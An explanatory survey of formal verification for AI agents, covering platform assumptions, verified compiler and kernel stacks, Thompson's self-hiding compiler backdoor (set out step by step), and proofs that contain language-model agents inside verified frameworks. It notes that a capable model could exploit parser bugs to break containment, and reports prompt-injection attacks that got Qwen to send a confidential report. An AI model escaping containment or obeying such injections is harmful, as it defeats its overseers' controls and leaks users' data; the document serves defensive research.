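# Formal verification of AI agents on uncertain or adversarial platforms

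## What a proof about a running program takes for granted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as its designers intend. Unlike a test, which tries a program on some inputs, a proof covers all of them, and a computer can check every step. Researchers have verified compilers and whole operating-system kernels this way, of which seL4 is the best-known kernel. Some hope to do the same for AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf.

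To run, a program needs a compiler to turn it into machine instructions, an operating system to give it memory and processor time, a processor to execute the instructions, and somebody to own and run the machine. Together these make up the program's platform. A proof about the running program needs a description of the platform, and the guarantee can be relied on only as far as that description is accurate. An agent may run on rented servers, on hardware that nobody has fully documented, or on the computer of someone who wants it to fail. How much a proof can still guarantee in those conditions is an open research question.

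### An agent that pays bills

Suppose a small agent pays its owner's bills and must never spend more than 100 euros a day. It keeps a running total of the day's spending in memory. When a bill arrives, the agent adds the amount to the total. If the sum exceeds 100, it refuses the bill. Otherwise it stores the new total and then orders the payment. It pauses over midnight and resets the total to zero before taking the next bill.

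A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a component must do. In our example, the specification S is that the agent's payments on any day add up to at most 100 euros. S does not mention the running total. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, explains in *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* that a specification usually describes what a system should achieve and leaves the method open, so an agent that added up its receipts afresh each time would also meet S. An agent that never paid anything would meet it too. To find such gaps, Chlipala suggests that a company imagine its biggest competitor writing any program that meets the specification. S fails this test because the competitor could write the agent that never pays. A full specification would also require the agent to pay the bills that fit under the limit, but the limit alone is enough for what follows.

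The proof that the program meets S goes by induction. Let P be the amount the agent has really spent so far today. The claim is that at every moment

P ≤ total ≤ 100.

At the start of the first day, P and the stored total are both 0. When the agent refuses a bill, neither changes. Before it accepts one, it checks that the new total is at most 100. It then stores that total before ordering the payment, so P never exceeds the stored total. At midnight P drops to 0, and the stored total also drops to 0 before any new payment. No other step changes either number. So P never exceeds 100, which proves S.

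Nearly every line of this proof assumes something about the machine. "Stores the new total" assumes that the next read of that memory cell returns the number last written there. "Has just checked" assumes that the processor adds and compares correctly and then follows the branch that matches the answer. "No other step touches either number" assumes that neither the administrator nor any other program on the computer interferes. The mention of midnight assumes that the computer's clock reaches midnight once a day.

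A proof about a running program has to use a machine model, a mathematical description of the hardware, in place of the physical device. In such a model, memory might be a table of numbers and each instruction a rule for changing the table. The platform assumption, M, is the premise that the real platform behaves according to the machine model.

Real systems involve several such descriptions, because engineers build them in layers, each of which uses the level below through a described interface. Source code relies on the rules of a programming language, compiled code on the processor's instruction set, and the instruction set on circuits. The relation that ties one level to the next is refinement: a lower-level system refines a higher-level description if the description allows everything the system can do. The idea goes back to at least the 1970s, and Chlipala credits an early paper to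 Niklaus Wirth, the inventor of the Pascal language. For the agent, let a behaviour be a possible sequence of dated payments and refusals. Write B(model) for the behaviours the program can show on the machine model and B(real) for those it can show on the actual machine, and read S as the set of behaviours that stay within the limit. Then

B(real) ⊆ B(model) ⊆ S.

The induction above establishes the second inclusion. M supplies the first, and nobody has proved it.

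### If M, then S

Every theorem about a running program therefore has the form M ⇒ S, meaning that if the platform satisfies M, the agent satisfies S. M is often implicit.

In *From C to Interaction Trees*, Nicolas Koh and colleagues (2018) verify a full-sized example, a networked server written in C. Their S describes acceptable behaviour as if the server dealt with one client at a time. Their M includes a formal account of what each C statement does, taken from the verified compiler CompCert, and a set of axioms about the operating system, CertiKOS. Networks buffer messages and mix several connections together, so what a client observes may not match S even when nothing has gone wrong. They adapted the notion of refinement to allow for this. If the operating system broke one of the axioms, the proof would still be correct, but it would no longer guarantee the server's behaviour.

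For example, suppose the bill-paying agent has spent 90 euros today, so its stored total is 90, or 1011010 in binary. An electrical disturbance flips the leading 1 to a 0, which changes the total to 26. When a bill for 70 euros arrives, the agent computes 26 + 70 = 96, finds that this is under the limit and pays, bringing the day's actual spending to 160 euros. The theorem is still true, because an implication with a false premise is true whatever happens next, and the premise that memory returns what the program last wrote there was false. But the theorem no longer gives the owner a reason to believe S.

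A false M does not always cause harm. If the disturbance had flipped the last digit instead, the total would have read 91, and the agent would have been only one euro too strict. But the proof cannot show which of the two flips will happen, because both lie outside the machine model.

The trusted base consists of the parts that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not check. Here it contains S, which may not capture what the owner wants, along with M and the program that checked the proof. The checker is the least worrying part. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, note that small checking programs suffice even for proofs about AI-written code, and a sceptic can always repeat the check on a different computer.

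M is a much bigger thing to trust, and for most real platforms nobody has written it down. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod count several successes in specifying processors, languages and operating systems, but each took a substantial group of researchers many years. Sometimes no consistent M exists. One stage of GCC, a widely used C compiler, treats a pointer (a stored memory address) as tied to the object it came from, while a later stage treats it as a plain integer. The two treatments permit incompatible optimisations, so no single account of pointers fits the whole compiler.

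Even a complete and consistent M would be a claim about a physical object. In a mailing-list message headed *Correctness by Construction*, the software engineer Michael Jackson takes up Brian Cantwell Smith's point, from the 1986 paper "The Limits of Correctness", that the physical world is not a formal system and that there is no theory of how to get from an informal thing to a formal model of it. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, calls for research towards a theory that "links functional specification to physical states of affairs". Jackson thinks a discipline is needed more than a theory. Either way, the evidence for M has to come from testing, inspection and experience with the hardware, not from a proof.

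*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* separates the same two problems. A proof can close the gap between a specification and its implementation, but not the gap between the specification and the world. The essay recommends verification as one safeguard among several because information can leak through side channels, which are routes outside the described interface. For example, the time a program takes to answer can leak information, and a machine model that leaves out time cannot represent that leak.

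### Where the question comes from

Programmers have mostly been able to treat M as settled. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) call this perhaps the most salient difference between verifying ordinary software and verifying AI. The correctness of ordinary software is relative to a "fixed and known machine model", whereas AI systems, and robots especially, operate in surroundings that their designers know only partly. Russell and colleagues want a theorem for agents that has the same form as M ⇒ S but a different premise: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. They point out that a verified agent may still disappoint, either because φ is false in the real world or because people dislike the result even though the agent satisfies ψ. For example, a robot vacuum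 cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible may keep emptying its container so that it can clean up the same dirt again.

That contrast assumes the machine can be trusted, an assumption Chlipala questions in the essay series *Structure and Guarantees*. The series argues for building trustworthy AI on proofs that cover all the layers of a system together. A sceptic can object to any proof about a program by asking what happens if the compiler has a bug, or the processor, and so on down to quantum mechanics. Chlipala's answer, in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, is to choose a level at which to stop and prove everything above it as one unit, which leaves only the top and bottom specifications to trust.

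He closes the essay with an objection to his own programme. Verified stacks so far have assumed "perfect knowledge of the lower-level abstractions they run on", but real AI agents will have to cope with uncertain and even adversarial platforms.

The objection is a good one because it goes straight for the bottom specification, which the method leaves in the trusted base by design. Extending the proof downwards moves the bottom from the compiler to the instruction set, or from there to the circuits, and each move removes real risks. There is still a bottom afterwards. (Chlipala's general inclination, here as elsewhere, is to redesign the surroundings until they are easier to reason about.)

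### The world and the platform

Formally, one can treat the platform as another partly known part of the environment and fold M into φ. The newsletter *Computer Things* divides things this way, separating a program's internal components from the world outside. Its examples of outside forces include a temperature sensor that the program reads and an unrelated program that shuts others down when the computer gets too hot. These affect an agent differently, because the sensor may give a wrong reading to an agent that otherwise works, while the second program can shut down the agent itself.

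The difference matters for a remedy that Russell and colleagues propose. They suggest that when designers don't know the environment, it may be practical to verify that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, without modelling the real environment. This works well for mistaken bills. If the electricity company sends the same bill twice, the agent may pay it twice, but it still stays under 100 euros, because S concerns the agent's payments and not whether the bills were right. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) repeats the suggestion and adds that it places a much heavier burden on the specification.

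The remedy fails when applied to the platform. The agent's only knowledge of what it has spent today is the number in memory. If that number changes from 90 to 26, the agent still acts correctly given what it knows, but it overspends.

A platform fault is harder for an agent to detect than an error in the outside world, because it can corrupt the reasoning that would detect it. When a bank reports an odd balance, an agent can ask again, consult its own records or stop, all of which need memory and a processor that work. An agent might keep two copies of its total and compare them before each payment, which will catch most single flipped bits. But the comparison runs on the same processor as everything else, and a fault that skips it disables the safeguard. Detection therefore still rests on a premise about the platform, though a weaker one than M.

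In other respects the platform is the easier of the two. People designed and documented it, and a memory chip is far more predictable than a city street. M is true nearly all the time on ordinary computers, which is why verified software has been useful.

### Uncertain and adversarial platforms

On an uncertain platform, the faults are accidental. A memory chip ages, a compiler has a bug, or the agent runs on a different graphics processor from the one its developers used. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* lists the last kind, "portability bugs" that arise from differences in libraries, environment or hardware, among the bugs that would be particularly undesirable in a project to build superintelligence.

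On an adversarial platform, someone chooses the faults to defeat the agent. Usually this is the host, the party that controls the machine. A host who wants the agent to overspend can write 0 into the total before each bill, restore a copy of the memory from early morning, or put the clock forward so that the agent starts a new day at noon. A deliberate fault may even be the same physical event as an accidental one, such as a bit-flip. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, points to the Rowhammer attack, in which an attacker reads certain memory cells over and over until bits in nearby cells flip.

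Suppose a stray disturbance has a one in a million chance of flipping a particular bit on a given day. For the agent that keeps two copies of its total, the chance that the same bit flips in both copies that day is one in a million million, if the copies fail independently. But a hostile host that knows about the second copy will change both, so the chance becomes 1.

On an uncertain platform, a proof can weight faults by how often they occur and tolerate a rare combination of them. This requires a premise about how frequent and independent the faults are. Fault frequencies don't help if the platform is adversarial, because the host will pick the rare combination on purpose. The proof must then cover every action the host can take, so it needs a premise that limits those actions.

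Hillel Wayne, who writes about specification languages, models an adversary as a participant who can do everything the others can and more. The protection a proof gives depends on what those extra abilities are. Consider an attacker who can only send the agent bills. Chlipala argues in *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* that a proof of almost any useful specification already defeats attackers of this kind. If a malformed bill could overwrite the agent's memory, the attacker could set the total to 0 and push the agent over its limit. S would then be false on the machine model, and the proof would have failed, even though S doesn't mention memory attacks. The argument is sound, but it applies only within M. It rules out attacks through the agent's inputs, but not a host that changes the total directly.

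No proof can guarantee how an agent will behave if the host can do anything at all, because such a host could delete the agent and run a program that sends the bank an order for 1,000 euros. A guarantee for an agent on a hostile machine must therefore assume some limit on what the host can do, for instance that it cannot guess a secret key or tamper with the inside of a sealed chip.

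## How verified computing stacks are joined, layer by layer

Most verified systems so far run on machines that their builders understand well and want to function correctly. For such machines, researchers can prove part of the platform assumption M. They specify exactly what the compiler must do, prove that it does so, and combine that proof with the one about the program. M then covers only the processor and whatever else lies below the compiler, and researchers can repeat the process for the processor.

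### Matching two layers step by step

Take the line of the bill-paying agent that adds an accepted bill to the running total. In the source code it is a single step:

total := total + bill

The compiler turns this line into three machine instructions. The processor loads the number in memory cell 4000 into a register (a small store inside the processor), adds the bill to it, and writes the result back to cell 4000.

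To prove that the compiled code does what the source does, a verifier first chooses a relation R between source states and machine states. Here R holds when cell 4000 contains the value of the variable total and the machine is about to run the instructions for the next source line.

1. R holds at the start, because total and cell 4000 are both 0 and both programs are at their first line.
2. Whenever R holds and the source takes a step, the machine can take one or more steps that order the same payments and restore R. If total is 40 and the bill is 25, the source goes to 65 in one step. The machine passes through two states in which cell 4000 still contains 40, and reaches 65 with its third instruction.
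3. By induction on the number of steps, every run of the source has a matching run of the machine with the same payments.

This is a forward simulation. It shows that the machine can do what the source does, but the owner wants to know that the machine does nothing else. If the machine is deterministic, the simulation proves both, because the machine has only one run for a given sequence of bills. That run must be the one the proof constructed, so B(machine) ⊆ B(source).

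When several processor cores share a memory, or a device can interrupt at any moment, the machine has many possible runs. The traditional remedy is backward simulation, which looks for source steps that explain each machine step. This is awkward because a machine instruction often carries out only part of a source step. Gruetter's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Techniques for Foundational End-to-End Verification of Systems Stacks*, avoids the problem by using omnisemantics, a style of language definition that makes forward simulation work for nondeterministic languages too.

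The method also reaches down into hardware. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, designed a small processor, Silver, and proved that its circuit carries out its instruction set. Their theorem has this form: for every n there is an m such that

R(circuit after m clock cycles, instruction set after n instructions).

An instruction takes several clock cycles, and sometimes the circuit has to wait for memory. Lööw and colleagues call the correspondence between instructions and the circuit quite weak because it doesn't cover the cycles in between. They needed a separate proof that the processor changes nothing visible in any clock cycle after a program ends, to show that the program's result stays the same.

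### Why the middle descriptions drop out

Suppose one team proves that the agent's source code meets S, another that the compiler preserves behaviour, and a third that the circuit carries out the instruction set. Refinement is transitive, so the results form a chain:

B(circuit) ⊆ B(machine code) ⊆ B(source) ⊆ S.

It follows that B(circuit) ⊆ S. This statement refers only to the circuit and the spending limit S, which fits on one line. It no longer includes the definitions of the programming language and the instruction set, either of which may be as long as a book.

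Someone who relies on the conclusion does not have to check those definitions. Suppose the definition of the instruction set mistakenly makes ADD subtract. The proof about the circuit would fail if the circuit adds, and even if the circuit also subtracts, the compiler's proof would fail because the compiler uses ADD to translate the plus sign in the source. A mistake in the definition of the multiplication instruction could go undetected if the compiler never uses that instruction, but then it cannot affect the agent.

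S and the circuit description lack this protection because each adjoins another layer on only one side. There is no proof above S that would fail if S left out something the owner wanted, and none below the circuit description that would fail if it were wrong about the physical chip.

Lööw and colleagues built a complete chain for a program that counts words. They wrote it in CakeML, a functional programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that it meets its specification. Running the compiler inside the theorem prover then produced the machine code and a proof about it. That proof still assumed that the code is in the right part of memory, that certain pointers fall on word boundaries, and that every call to outside code, such as a request to read input, behaves as modelled. They wrote and verified the code that handles those calls, reduced the assumptions to one about the initial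 contents of memory, and combined the proof with Silver's theorem to get a result about the circuit. If the memory starts with the right contents and the input is no longer than about 5 megabytes, the machine eventually halts with the correct count, unless it runs out of memory first.

The work revealed that part of the premise about pointers in the CakeML compiler's top-level theorem contradicted itself. No machine could satisfy the premise, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The fault was easy to fix, but it was found only because somebody tried to prove the premise for a particular machine.

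### The 101st element

Separate proofs can both be correct and still not fit together. Chlipala's example in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* is a program that tries to read element 101 of a 100-element sequence. In C this is undefined behaviour, which means the program has broken the language's rules and the compiler may let it do anything. The rule allows compilers to produce faster code. They can't determine in general whether a program will ever make such a read, so they optimise on the assumption that it won't. But the program's author may have verified it under a definition in which the read returns a safe default such as 0.

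Suppose the bill-paying agent also keeps a log of the day's payments. The log has 100 slots, and the running total is stored in memory just after slot 100. Before making payment number i, the agent copies yesterday's entry out of slot i. It then checks whether i is greater than 100 and, if so, refuses the bill because the log is full. If the language defines an out-of-bounds read to return 0, this is safe, since reading slot 101 gives 0 and the next line refuses the bill. C leaves such reads undefined, so the compiler can assume that i is at most 100 once the program has read slot i. The check therefore looks redundant, and the compiler deletes it.

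One day the agent pays 100 bills of 90 cents, 90 euros in all. Then a bill for 5 euros arrives. The compiled agent has lost the check that would refuse it, so it stores a new total of 95, orders the payment and writes 5 into slot 101, the memory cell that holds the running total. Because the total is now 5, the agent accepts another bill for 90 euros, which brings the day's spending to 185 euros.

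Neither team made a mistake in its proof. Write L1 for the kinder definition of the language and L2 for C's. What they proved was

- for the program: B(source under L1) ⊆ S;
- for the compiler: if the source has no undefined behaviour under L2, then B(machine code) ⊆ B(source under L2).

A proof checker won't join the two lines, even though "source" appears in both, because the terms in the middle differ. If both teams use L2, the program's author must show that the agent never reads outside the log. This is false for payment 101, so the proof fails there, and the obvious repair is to move the check above the read. If both teams use L1 instead, the compiler's proof fails at the optimisation that deletes the check.

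The exception for undefined behaviour is a standard part of compiler theorems. In *Certified Compilers*, Averill (2026) informally states the theorem for each stage of CompCert, the verified C compiler: if the stage translates a program without error, the result behaves as the original did, unless the original had undefined behaviour, in which case there is no guarantee. Kanabar (2024) points out that people who verify programs for such a compiler can reason from the same formal definition of the language as the compiler's own proof. They do have to use that definition, though. In the 2023 thesis *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, Erbsen recommends proving both the client and the implementation of every interface, then stating the overall theorem without mentioning the interfaces.

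Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) encountered a mismatch of this kind when they verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The kernel had two routes for sending text to the console, one for its own messages and one for user programs. Each route checked that the output queue had room and then wrote to it. Each had a correct proof, but that proof assumed the route alone controlled the queue. The proof of the whole system could not give both routes exclusive control of the same device. If both had run at once, the queue could have overflowed. The fix was a single lock for both routes.

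### What the existing stacks prove, and where they stop

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel's verification, the 2009 proof showed only that the kernel's C code matches its specification. The developers later added a tool that checks the compiled kernel against the C code, so the compiler and linker no longer have to be trusted on the architectures the tool supports. Further proofs show that the kernel stops one application from altering another's data or learning its secrets without authorisation.

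seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list of what remains. The hardware must work as the model predicts, and nobody may tamper with it. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, must be right, and so must the management of caches and of the table that speeds up address translation. The proof begins after the kernel has loaded, so it leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved, because they could overwrite the kernel. The treatment of virtual memory depends partly on human judgement about which conditions to prove. The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing.

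Which seL4 proofs apply also depends on the hardware. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists correctness down to the binary code and all the main security proofs for one 32-bit Arm board, the Sabre Lite. For x64, the architecture of most desktop computers, it lists only functional correctness of the C code, excluding the kernel's optimised "fast path". *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the company Proofcraft has since finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. An owner who hears that an agent runs on "verified seL4" therefore needs to know which board it uses to tell which proofs apply.

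The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects since 2009 in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code, but developers have found small defects in every class of code the proofs don't cover.

**CompCert.** CompCert's proof covers translation from C to the target processor's assembly language and ends at a formal description of that language. It assumes that the processor and any operating system behave correctly. Testing provides some of the best evidence that the proof matters. seL4's developers quote a study that tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. As of early 2011, about six processor-years of testing had found no case in which the development version of CompCert produced wrong code. Csmith had found such errors in every other compiler in the study.

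**CakeML on Silver.** Before Silver, a user of CakeML had to trust an operating system, a model of an Arm or Intel processor, and the manufacturer's silicon. With the stack that Lööw and colleagues built, the user instead trusts a formal account of Verilog, a common language for describing circuits. They still assume that a commercial tool, Vivado, correctly turns the Verilog into a configuration for an FPGA (a reconfigurable chip), that the FPGA and the memory module work, and that a Python script on a neighbouring Arm processor loads the memory properly. They say they chose this set-up for convenience and could shrink it with little effort. They gave up speed to get so complete a proof. CakeML takes two or three seconds to compile a one-line program on a modern Intel processor and about four hours on Silver.

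**The lightbulb.** *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) describes a verified device that switches a lightbulb on and off in response to network commands. It is closer to an ordinary device than Silver, which has a purpose-built instruction set and whose programs start with their input already in memory. The lightbulb device uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that industry also uses. A single correctness proof in the Coq proof assistant (since renamed Rocq) covers the application, device drivers, compiler and processor. The proof ends at the description of the circuit, so it assumes that the FPGA, the network hardware and the bulb work correctly.

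The successor to the verified lightbulb stops one layer higher and covers more software. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) proved correct all the software on a small controller that opens a garage door only for the holder of a private key. They used different languages and methods for different parts, including hand-written machine code, and combined the results in one theorem. They say its specification refers only to machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves. A sceptic has to trust that the processor follows the RISC-V description and that Coq's proof-checking core is sound, but need not trust any compiler or other verification tool. This work and the lightbulb are the case studies in Erbsen's thesis, which describes a project that took several people several years.

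**xv6.** The 2026 proof of xv6 covers much of what seL4's list leaves out: boot code, assembly, address translation, and devices that write directly to memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a theorem about the bytes of the compiled kernel, running on the official RISC-V model and their own models of memory, devices and power failures. It implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will print anything, and it does not cover leaks between programs.

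The kernel has 6,657 lines of source code, and its proof has about 1.6 million. AI agents wrote about four fifths of the proof text, and conventional tools generated the rest. The work took 102 days and about 6,000 human prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Hardly any of the proof text belongs to the trusted base. The statement of the console theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines for the processor model.

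A person still has to read those definitions. Every proof had passed the checker when Kaashoek and Zeldovich, near the end of the project, asked an agent whether all the work was complete. It replied that the theorem about surviving crashes was vacuous, because the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its factory contents at every reboot. An agent had recorded this earlier in one bullet point of a long design document, which neither Kaashoek nor Zeldovich had read in full.

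The official RISC-V model, at the bottom of the stack, also had a fault that let one processor core restore a page of memory that another had just removed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it because it made one of their theorems impossible to prove. This was partly luck, because an error that made the model better behaved than real chips would have made the proofs easier and gone unnoticed. To catch errors of that kind, they rely on tests that compare the model with an emulator, a simulated processor design and a real board.

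### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack that no inspection of source code can reveal. Chlipala sets out the steps in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*. With the bill-paying agent as the target, they are these:

1. The attacker edits the compiler's source code so that the compiler recognises the agent's program and adds a backdoor to it, for example an extra payment to the attacker each night.
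2. The attacker makes a second edit, so that the compiler also recognises its own source code and adds both edits to that.
3. The attacker compiles the compiler with itself and installs the result everywhere.
4. The attacker deletes both edits from the source code.

The source code of the agent and of the compiler is now clean. But whenever somebody builds a new compiler from that source, the installed compiler puts the edits back in. Only an analyst who reads the machine code can find them.

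A verified compiler can close this route. It comes with a proof that, for every program p, compile(p) behaves as p does. If the compiler is written in the language it compiles, the proof also covers the compiler's own source, so the compiled compiler behaves as its source does. By induction, so does every later generation built from that source. CakeML can compile itself this way, but CompCert cannot, because it compiles C and is written in Coq's own language.

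The induction needs a sound first step. If Thompson's poisoned compiler built the first copy, a theorem about the source code would not apply to that copy. CakeML's developers avoid the problem by evaluating the compiler on its own source inside the theorem prover, where each step of the calculation is a logical inference. The machine code then comes with a proof, and no installed compiler has translated it. Another defence is to prove theorems about the final bytes, as the verifiers of xv6 did, because a backdoor would be among those bytes and the proof would fail. Any change to the source alters the whole binary, so the proofs then need repair, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that agents could do this within several hours each time.

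Both defences move the opening for Thompson's trick but don't eliminate it. A tampered version of Vivado could recognise the design of the Silver processor and add a hidden circuit to it. The proof checker is also a program, built by an ordinary compiler and run on an ordinary computer, so an attacker could make it accept a false theorem. Using a second checker, written by other people and run on a different kind of machine, makes this much harder because the attacker has to corrupt both checkers in the same way.

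A compiler's output can also leak information while being correct. Chlipala imagines a compiler that serves several customers at once. Because a source program has many correct translations, the compiler could choose among those of one customer's program in a way that reveals another customer's source code, and every translation would still satisfy the correctness theorem.

### Why builders assumed full knowledge of the layers below

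Each of these proofs uses an exact description of the layer beneath it. This was a sensible choice for the people who built the stacks, largely because it let them divide the work. Someone who verifies a program needs to know the interface below it, but not how that interface is implemented. Lööw and colleagues plan to redesign Silver to make it faster while leaving its instruction set essentially unchanged, so the proofs about software should carry over. *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter, 2020) describes replacing the hardware and the software of a conventional controller separately, and each verified piece worked with its mainstream counterpart. Joining the pieces can also take little proof code. In xv6, the proofs of individual functions take up about 446,000 lines, and the files that link them to one another take up about 3,300.

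An exact assumption also has the same form as a theorem, so someone else can prove it later. The correctness proof for CakeML's compiler made many assumptions about the environment in which compiled programs run. When Lööw and colleagues proved most of these for the Silver processor, the compiler's own proof needed only minor corrections. New evidence may show that a chip does not match its description, but it cannot overturn the proof that the program's behaviour follows from that description.

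A weaker premise would have made the proof much harder. If the compiler proof had assumed only that each instruction works correctly with a probability of 99.9999 per cent, a program that executes a billion instructions a day would meet about a thousand faults daily, and a useful proof would have to follow what each fault might do to every later step. Real processors are far more reliable, and software bugs were a much more common cause of failure, so it made sense to treat the processor as perfect and spend the effort on the software. It also helped that builders could choose the machine, for example by buying a Sabre Lite to get seL4's strongest guarantees.

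## What recent proofs about AI agents assume beneath them

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee, then at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how a computer could safely run a stranger's program. Their first case was the packet filter, a small program that a user asks the operating system to run on every message arriving from the network. A faulty filter could crash the whole machine. In their scheme, proof-carrying code, the stranger sends a proof along with the program:

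1. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a filter may read the message and a small scratch area but no other memory.
2. The stranger attaches a proof that the program's machine code obeys the policy.
3. From the machine code it has received, the host computes a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
4. The host checks that the proof establishes this formula. If it does, the host runs the program without watching it any further.

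The host doesn't have to trust the stranger, the stranger's compiler or the network. If somebody alters the program on the way, the host rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered program, in which case that program is safe too.

The scheme protects the host from the program, but it doesn't protect the program. Suppose the bill-paying agent arrives with a proof that it touches only its own memory. Checking the proof establishes that the host's other files are safe. The agent's owner still learns nothing about the host, which can overwrite the total. Even a proof of the spending limit S would depend on M, a claim about the host's machine.

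Most recent verification of AI agents follows Necula and Lee in treating the platform as trusted and the program, or rather the language model inside it, as untrusted. A succinct proof, which is a short cryptographic proof that a machine did a computation correctly, serves the opposite case, in which the platform is untrusted.

### Proving things about the software around the model

An AI agent usually consists of a language model that proposes actions and an ordinary program, called an agentic framework, that carries them out. Nobody knows how to prove much about what a large model will propose. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) instead proves something about the framework.

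They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the model as a procedure with no body, which may return any value of the right type. The verifier must therefore consider every action the model could propose, so the proof holds even if the model is mistaken or adversarial.

Imagine that a language model reads the bills for the bill-paying agent and proposes payments. The framework is in some state s, which includes the stored total. It receives an action a from the model, produces an event e (a payment or a refusal) and moves to a new state s′. A policy Π is a condition on these four things. Here it could be:

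Π(s, a, e, s′): if e is a payment of b euros, then total(s) + b ≤ 100 and total(s′) = total(s) + b.

The theorem has two premises. The first is that in an abstract model of the framework, the policy holds at every step for every sequence of actions. The second is that the concrete framework refines the abstract one. Refinement here means that every concrete step has a matching abstract step with the same action and a related event, and that if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the concrete one.

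It follows that every step of the concrete framework obeys Π, no matter what chooses the actions. The proof matches the two frameworks step by step, as compiler proofs do. The abstract run obeys Π by the first premise, and the concrete run obeys it too because it refines the abstract run.

This "concrete framework" is still a state machine described in Dafny. To draw conclusions about a deployed agent, Moon and Varshney must also assume what they call effect exclusivity, which means that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the verified interface. This assumption is a large part of the platform assumption M.

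The method was applied to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework of about 100 lines. The verified policy allows an agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents, over four runs. Dafny accepted all of them, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the framework. The verified code was then compiled to Python, and in tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

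Part of one accepted proof was vacuous. The second example agent looks up documents, but the specification template had no field for documents, only one for tool calls. In the run where the models had access to the framework's source code while drafting the property, they detected the mismatch and left the tool-call field unused. Dafny then proved that every recorded tool call was on the approved list, which was true because there were no recorded tool calls. The specification passed three automatic quality checks, including one meant to catch vacuous proofs.

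The trusted base includes the policy, the relations between the abstract and concrete descriptions, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the model's raw text into a typed action. The theorem does not cover bugs in Python, the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware, nor does it cover timing and side channels. Moon and Varshney compare these exclusions to seL4's exclusion of hardware faults and recommend running the framework inside a sandbox. They recognize that a sandbox can also be flawed, and mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let users gain administrator rights and went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

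They argue that their guarantee, unlike one based on a model's training, does not weaken as models become more capable. That is true of the theorem, but much less clear for the premise of effect exclusivity. The parser has to read whatever text the model writes, and a more capable model is more likely to find text that exploits a bug in the parser or in Python.

### Permissions that run out

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) divides the work similarly for permissions with quotas. It has a core written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and Python code around the core that runs the agent's tools. The Python code sends each proposed call to the core and carries it out only if the core allows it.

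Agenra's quotas limit the number of uses, not the amount spent, so the owner would have to express the spending limit as a number of capped payments. The owner could grant a single permission for ten payments of up to 10 euros each. The agent could then spend at most 100 euros per task, but it would have to refuse an 11-euro bill. Agenra has no timed reset, so the application would also have to start a new task each day.

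One of the theorems covers this case. Starting from a fresh task, every action the core admits has a matching permission on both the user's list and the application's, and no permission is used beyond its quota. The proof is an induction over admitted calls, much like the one for the running total. The core counts each call against the quota before the tool runs, and the call still counts if the tool fails, for the same reason that the bill-paying agent stores its new total before it orders a payment.

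Most of the paper is about changing permissions safely, which is hard because widening a permission can block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the core searches the permissions in that order. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. The agent can also now delete A twice, which it couldn't do before.

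The main theorem identifies changes that cannot break any sequence of calls that used to work: raising quotas, adding permissions at the end of the list, and swapping neighbouring permissions that never match the same call. For a raised quota, the proof shows that the new list always has at least as much left at each position as the old one. So whenever the old list has a permission for a call, the new list has one at the same position or earlier. If it is earlier, the old permission at that position must already have run out, so the new one still has at least as much left after the call uses it. The theorem assumes that calls happen one at a time and that outside services give the same answers under both policies. It does not show that the new policy is safe, since raising an email quota from one to two, for example, also permits a second email.

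Shivakumar and colleagues tested their checks on 51 revisions that they wrote themselves. The checks certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. Checking a revision typically took about a tenth of a second.

The Agenra paper also reports trials with live agents. Without a guard, fixed attacks got Qwen, a language model, to send a confidential report in 15 of 20 trials, and another model, Hermes, in 1 of 20. Neither model sent the report when guarded by Agenra or by a simple handwritten guard. Under attack, Qwen completed only 5 of 20 tasks and Hermes 10 of 20, with or without a guard. These trials are some evidence that checking calls works, but not that the proofs made it work better.

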